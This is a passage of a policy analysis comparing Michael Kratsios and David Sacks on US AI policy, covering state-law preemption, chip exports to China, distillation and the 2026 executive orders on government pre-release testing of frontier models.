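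The exemption is a good answer to the claim about start-ups in general. It is a weaker answer for companies trying to catch up with Anthropic, because they would probably pass $500 million in revenue well before they became serious rivals. Sacks also made a claim about motive, but a company can profit from a rule it sincerely believes in.

The argument resumed in September 2026, when Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He called for slower AI development and proposed a three-part plan for regulating the industry. Altman and Elon Musk responded favorably. Sacks asked why the companies needed permission, arguing that they could slow down themselves if they believed AI was moving too fast. Bolt (2026) presented his argument sympathetically in *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff*.

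One reply, from Amodei's essay, is that commercial incentives push companies into a "race to the bottom". A company that slows down alone loses customers and investors to rivals that keep going, and the world may be no safer. Companies that agree to slow down together could face antitrust lawsuits. Sacks's point still has some force against Anthropic in particular, because the leading company has the most room to slow down.

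In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) started from a suspicion much like Sacks's but reached nearly the opposite conclusion. He noted that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to go public. He saw this as a reason not to let the industry police itself, and argued that regulation can change the incentives that drive the race.

Sacks prefers product liability to government approval of models, according to *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026). Under liability, a company may release what it likes but has to pay if its product injures someone. Fear of lawsuits encourages companies to be careful, and officials do not have to predict which models are dangerous. Constantin pointed out that the European Union, which the administration often criticizes, is taking a similar approach, with strict liability rules that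 start on 9 December 2026. Liability should work fairly well for common, limited harms, but it works badly for a catastrophe because no company can pay for damage that exceeds everything it owns, and a court can act only after the damage is done.

In November Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposing mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies and a government power to block risky training. A company would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Sacks again called the plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). The plan would put the heaviest burden on the most advanced companies, including Anthropic. But it would also let officials stop a new competitor's training run, which is the kind of control over AI that Sacks fears most.

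### Who heard them

Most of Kratsios's audiences come with his job. He testified about the Action Plan to a Senate Commerce subcommittee in September 2025 and to a House Science subcommittee in January 2026. He gave his other major speeches of the period to think tanks, scientists, diplomats and foreign ministers. Sacks could speak whenever he liked on *All-In*, whose listeners include many founders and investors, and he answered critics on X within hours. He also appeared regularly on business television.

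The audience seems to affect how each man describes China. *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China* (Moriarty, 2026) reports that Sacks, on Larry Kudlow's Fox Business program in June 2026, warned that the United States was only six to nine months ahead and that overregulation could cost it the lead. Four months earlier, in New Delhi, Kratsios had told foreign governments that American chips were "many times more advanced" than the alternatives and that American AI services were better for nearly every use. They could both be right, since the United States could have a large lead in chips and a small one in models. But a narrow lead gives voters and lawmakers a good reason to avoid new rules, while a foreign minister has more reason to buy American if the lead is wide.

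If Sacks's figure is right, Amodei's pause of 60 to 90 days would use up roughly a fifth to a half of the lead each time, unless China paused too. That would be a serious loss, but people who favor a pause can reply that a lead is valuable partly because it allows time for safety work.

The two men's audiences were never completely separate. Kratsios spoke to technology investors and founders at a retreat in Austin in April 2025, and Sacks lobbied Congress while in office.

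### Where they appeared together

Their most prominent joint event was the launch of the Action Plan in Washington on 23 July 2025. *All-In* hosted it with the Hill and Valley Forum, a group that brings technology investors and lawmakers together. Trump spoke and signed the three AI orders released that day. It was unusual for a podcast co-hosted by Sacks, a White House adviser, to help host the president's event, and the arrangement brought Kratsios's policy document to Sacks's audience.

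In the White House announcement, the two men said nearly the same thing. Kratsios said the plan would "cement U.S. dominance in artificial intelligence", and Sacks said the country "must win the AI race". Both mentioned American workers, but only Sacks warned against "Orwellian uses of AI".

They also both attended a meeting of the AI education task force at the White House that September, which Melania Trump led.

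A year later both addressed the G20 innovation meeting in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, Sacks by video and as an outside adviser. Axios' *Trump's AI team fractures over strategy against G20 backdrop* described the meeting in September 2026. Kratsios led the first day and credited American progress to "flexible policy frameworks" that attract private investment. Sacks told the ministers that he opposed a new regulator for AI because "a thicket of laws" already applied to it. Their messages were consistent with each other but fit less well with the debate in Washington, where the administration was still considering an AI body modeled on FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulatory organization.

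The visible rivalry at the meeting was between OSTP and the Commerce Department. Kratsios interviewed Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind by video. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick hosted the second day, when his guests included Altman and Jensen Huang, and told Axios that he had invited people "only in person". One source blamed poor coordination for Musk's absence, while another said Musk's team had always wanted a video appearance.

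Kratsios also brought up data centers with Musk. One of Axios's sources said officials had planned to avoid the subject because it was contentious before the midterm elections and Chinese representatives were in the room. He later told reporters that data centers were a "community decision". A White House spokesperson called the report of a rift "fake news", and Kratsios said "We're one team". But one of Axios's sources called OSTP a shop of "thinkers" that lacked Commerce's powers.

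## Where they differed: state laws, chips and the testing of models

Kratsios and Sacks split most clearly in May 2026, when Kratsios helped draft an executive order on testing AI models and Sacks urged Trump not to sign it. They wanted the same result on state laws, though Kratsios was more doubtful about what the White House could do without Congress. There is no record of them publicly disagreeing on chips, and both defended a policy of selling some chips to China and withholding the best ones.

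### State laws

The administration first tried to block state AI laws through Congress. An early version of the 2025 budget bill included a 10-year moratorium on them, which the Senate removed in July by a vote of 99 to 1. Congress later considered a similar ban for the annual defense bill, but that also failed. The White House had urged both attempts, according to AIP, a physics organization that covers science policy.

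At CSIS that month, Kratsios discussed the defeat and said that differing state laws were unfair to start-ups. But when his interviewer asked about pressuring states through federal grants and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), he called those tools "pretty niche". He thought the real solution needed Congress and some support from both parties.

A draft executive order that leaked in November relied heavily on those tools and added a Justice Department task force to sue states. Axios' *White House floats executive order to rein in state AI laws* (2025) reported that Sacks was involved in most of the agency work the draft called for. The Verge (2025) reported that every official with a task under the draft would have to consult him. In his post, he would also develop the proposal for a federal law, Fox News reported. The draft had a passage on "fear-based regulatory capture", according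 to Broadband Breakfast's *Conceptual Redline of Draft AI Executive Order and Final Order*. Sacks had used almost the same words about Anthropic a month earlier, so he or someone who shared his views probably influenced the text.

The White House apparently paused the draft after the leak (DLA Piper, 2025). On 8 December Trump and Sacks both posted that an order was coming, and Trump signed it three days later. *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), the final text, omits the passage on regulatory capture and divides the work as follows.

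| Task | Who carries it out | White House advisers consulted |
|---|---|---|
| Sue states over their AI laws | Attorney general | Sacks, Kratsios, the economic policy adviser and the White House counsel |
| Publish a list of "onerous" state laws | Commerce secretary | The same four |
| Consider attaching conditions to discretionary grants | Each agency | Sacks |
| Consider a national disclosure standard for AI models | FCC chairman | Sacks |
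| Explain when the federal ban on deceptive business practices overrides state AI laws | Federal Trade Commission chairman | Sacks |
| Write a proposal for Congress | Sacks and Kratsios jointly | None named |

Sacks was therefore the only adviser on the tools that Kratsios had called niche, and the two men shared the job that Kratsios considered the real solution. This may be a coincidence. Ordinary White House review could have added Kratsios's name to the text along with the economic adviser and the counsel, and Kratsios has not said that he asked for the change.

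Some of the strongest opposition came from conservatives who wanted to protect states' authority. Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida said the order "can't preempt state legislative action". He was right about the order itself, which depends on lawsuits, threats to funding and a statute that Congress would still have to pass. Representative Zoe Lofgren, a California Democrat, quoted him at a House hearing in January and submitted a letter against preemption from 36 attorneys general of both parties.

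In his post of 8 December, Sacks answered worries about child safety, local communities, creators and censorship. He said that general state laws protecting children would stay in force and that preemption would not make a town accept a data center. The signed order partly matches what he said, since it bars the proposal for Congress from overriding otherwise lawful state rules on child safety, data centers or states' own use of AI. But those exceptions apply only to the proposal, so the order does not stop the Justice Department from suing over a child safety law.

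Kratsios had to defend the order at that January hearing. In his prepared statement, *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (Kratsios, 2026), he asked for "regulatory clarity and certainty" and did not mention state laws. Under questioning, he argued that a patchwork of laws helps "deep-pocketed" technology companies most (transcript in Lima-Strong, 2026, *OSTP Director Kratsios Testifies on Trump AI Action Plan*). Representative Don Beyer asked how the administration would decide which laws were too burdensome. Kratsios replied that this was mostly a matter for the Commerce Department and "a process to be determined", according to IAPP's *How OSTP's Kratsios views future of US AI legislation, NIST's role*.

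That answer was correct, because the order made Commerce responsible for the list. But Roll Call's *White House holds back on national AI framework specifics* (2026) reported that he offered few details about his own assignment, the proposal he was supposed to be writing with Sacks. Even some Republicans at the hearing were wary of blanket preemption, according to MeriTalk's *Trump AI Plan Faces Lawmaker Skepticism Over State Preemption*.

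The White House published the proposal on 20 March 2026, a few days before Sacks left. In it, the White House asked Congress to override burdensome state AI laws and to rely on existing regulators instead of creating a new one. That fits the views both men have stated elsewhere.

By early October 2026, Congress had not passed the national standard that both Kratsios and Sacks wanted. Kratsios was right that the White House needed Congress, and Sacks's more aggressive approach had not produced the standard. By then, Scott Kupor, a co-chair of Trump's AI task force, was arguing that rigid legislation could become obsolete immediately, according to *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026).

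### Chips

Kratsios told CSIS in July 2025 that "the highest-end semiconductors" had to stay out of China. Two weeks earlier, the administration had agreed to let Nvidia resume sales there of the H20, a chip designed to be weak enough to meet earlier export limits. Commerce had blocked those sales in April. Kratsios said the new policy was not a "free-for-all", since Nvidia would need a license for each sale. He also praised the first Trump administration's limits on chipmaking machines and was interested in controlling their components as well. But he did not want to cut China off from everything.

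Sacks made the commercial case for selling more chips abroad. He argued that if Nvidia could not sell an older chip in China, Huawei would get the whole market and could spend the revenue on better chips. The Biden administration had planned to cap the number of advanced chips that many other countries could buy, and Sacks thought the caps would likewise push friendly governments toward Chinese suppliers. Kratsios had come to much the same view from trying to talk governments out of buying Huawei equipment.

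Sacks and Kratsios even played down smuggling in the same way. In June 2025 Sacks said that AI chips sit in server racks weighing two tons, so an inspector could visit a data center and count them. Kratsios told CSIS in July that the chips were not like "a bag of diamonds" and that officials could check whether they were still there. His interviewer had just cited a Financial Times report of more than $1 billion in smuggled Nvidia chips that year. Such checks work only if inspectors know where the chips went and can get into the building.

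Kratsios took remote access more seriously. A Chinese company can rent computing power in another country and train a model there without importing any chips. He wanted data center operators to verify their customers' identities and watch for very large training runs, which he thought were fairly easy to spot.

His position faced a harder test on 8 December 2025, when Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China and that the US government would take 25% of the revenue. The H200 is far more powerful than the H20 but was a generation behind Nvidia's best chips at the time. In January 2026, the Commerce Department began reviewing applications case by case instead of presuming it would refuse them.

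Kratsios is not on record as opposing this decision. It is consistent with his words if "highest-end" means only the newest generation. But then the limit rises each time Nvidia releases a better chip, so China can eventually buy chips that were off limits a year or two before. Critics of the sales object that the chips are useful for training advanced models even if Nvidia makes better ones.

Sacks's argument had a different problem. Within days of the announcement, he said China seemed to be turning down the H200 because it wanted to make its own chips. If Beijing keeps its companies from buying American chips, allowing sales to them does little to take customers from Huawei.

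On 23 April 2026 Kratsios sent federal agencies a memo accusing groups based mainly in China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to distill American models. In distillation, a developer sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. This gives Chinese companies a way to catch up without buying better chips. The groups used proxy accounts to avoid detection, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), which noted that the accusation could complicate Trump's coming visit to Beijing.

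The memo used tough language but made only cautious commitments. The government would share information about the campaigns with American companies, help them develop defenses and "explore" ways to hold the foreign groups accountable. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* pointed out that this did not yet penalize Chinese labs. Commerce could put them on its Entity List, which restricts exports to named organizations, and the president could impose sanctions, but OSTP can do neither. The State Department reportedly told diplomats the next day to raise the matter with other governments, so the memo had some support outside Kratsios's office.

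Sacks had accused the Chinese company DeepSeek of distilling OpenAI's models as early as January 2025, so the memo is not evidence of a split. Kratsios spoke more about enforcement and Sacks more about market share, which fits their jobs as well as their opinions. But the policies they defended were in some tension, because the administration was trying to stop Chinese labs from copying American models while letting them apply to buy better chips for training their own.

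### Testing before Mythos

The Commerce Department was initially responsible for testing AI models. In June 2025 Secretary Lutnick renamed the AI Safety Institute CAISI and made it the industry's main contact for testing. CAISI was to reach voluntary agreements with companies and evaluate their models for risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. The Action Plan then gave CAISI the lead in evaluating national security risks from frontier models, as the House Science Committee's *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026) explains.

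Kratsios saw CAISI mainly as a place to work out how to measure models. He told CSIS that evaluation was still an open scientific problem and that good standards would help a bank, for example, judge whether a model might leak its customers' data. IAPP reported that in January 2026 he called reliable standards "absolutely important" but did not endorse writing CAISI into law.

Anthropic made the issue more urgent in April, when it announced Claude Mythos, a model very good at finding and exploiting security flaws in software. The company gave access to a small group of partners so they could fix their systems first. Officials worried that hackers or foreign governments would soon have similar tools, and the White House began work on an order that would give the government an early look at such models.

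### The order Trump shelved in May

Kratsios was one of the officials who drafted it, along with National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and the White House staff secretary, Will Scharf, according to a Washington Post article reprinted as *Silicon override* (2026). Under the draft, companies could voluntarily show the government their most capable models up to 90 days before release. Agencies would look for dangerous abilities and prepare defenses. The draft explicitly ruled out a licensing requirement.

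Sacks no longer had a White House job, but the drafters briefed him that week. According to the Post's sources, he told them he could accept the order, though he wanted a shorter review period. Then he took his objections to Trump. On 21 May, Trump called off the signing ceremony hours before it was due to begin. Some company executives were already on their way to Washington.

Accounts differ on when Sacks objected. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) quotes an unnamed official as saying that Sacks called Trump that morning without telling anyone. Politico's *White House yanked AI order after David Sacks raised industry concerns* reports that he objected over several days and surprised some of the staff.

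Sacks was not the only influence on Trump, who also spoke with Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk, although Musk said their call came after the decision. One source told Axios that the main reason was that Trump "just hates regulation" (*Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order*, 2026).

According to the Post, Sacks warned that a voluntary system could become mandatory in practice and that reviews would slow American companies down, even on small updates. The drafters replied that 90 days was a maximum and that minor updates would not have to wait. The length was still a reasonable objection, since companies had released six models in a recent three-month period cited by Frazier and Rozenshtein, who supported the order.

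Sacks also feared that a future administration would abuse the system. White House officials answered that the order would not bind a later president. That did not address his concern, because it is easier to make an existing review compulsory than to build one from nothing. Steve Bannon and more than 60 other Trump supporters had just asked for mandatory testing, so the draft was already a compromise within Trump's coalition.

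This was a real difference over policy, but Sacks's view is clearer from the evidence than Kratsios's. Sacks tried to stop a text that Kratsios had helped write. Kratsios may have agreed with all of it, or he may have been carrying out an assignment from Trump's senior staff.

### The order Trump signed in June

Susie Wiles, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Cairncross revived the order within days. Trump settled on a compromise at a meeting on 1 June, which Sacks joined by phone, and signed the order the next day. Neither *Trump signs order designed to give government early look* (Duncan and Zakrzewski, 2026) nor WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order* mentions Kratsios at the meeting, but neither lists everyone who attended.

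The main change cut the review from 90 days to 30. Sacks called this "a game changer" because companies could take part without delaying their releases, but he still warned of "bureaucratic mission creep". Sean Cooksey, a former counsel to Vice President Vance, wrote in BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) that Sacks had won the battle over delay but "lost the war", since Trump had signed practically the same document.

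Cooksey is right about the text, but Sacks had asked for a shorter review before he asked Trump to stop the order, and he got one. He accepted the final version, which suggests that the 90 days mattered more to him than the principle of early government access.

The signed order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gives OSTP only an advisory role. Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA design the testing system, but must consult Kratsios, among others. The NSA director decides which models are powerful enough to count as "covered frontier models", again after consulting Kratsios. Companies can then give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners, whom they and the government choose together.

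The threshold for a covered model is classified. Dean Ball, who had drafted the Action Plan for Kratsios, called that a mistake because most researchers would not know whether their work had crossed the threshold.

### Commerce takes over

The June order gave Commerce only a consulting role, but the department soon had much more power. On 12 June Lutnick imposed export controls on Anthropic, and the company took its Fable and Mythos models offline until 1 July. Axios described the controls as "effectively creating a licensing regime", although the order Trump had signed ten days earlier disclaimed one.

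Sacks had warned of roughly this outcome, but it did not depend on whether the May draft was shelved. Commerce used export powers that it already had and that OSTP lacks.

Commerce has also ended up managing the voluntary reviews. By October it had reviewed leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, according to Curi. Curi placed Bessent and Wiles among the officials encouraging some oversight, and Sacks among those wary of anything that might slow development or reduce competition. She did not place Kratsios in either group.
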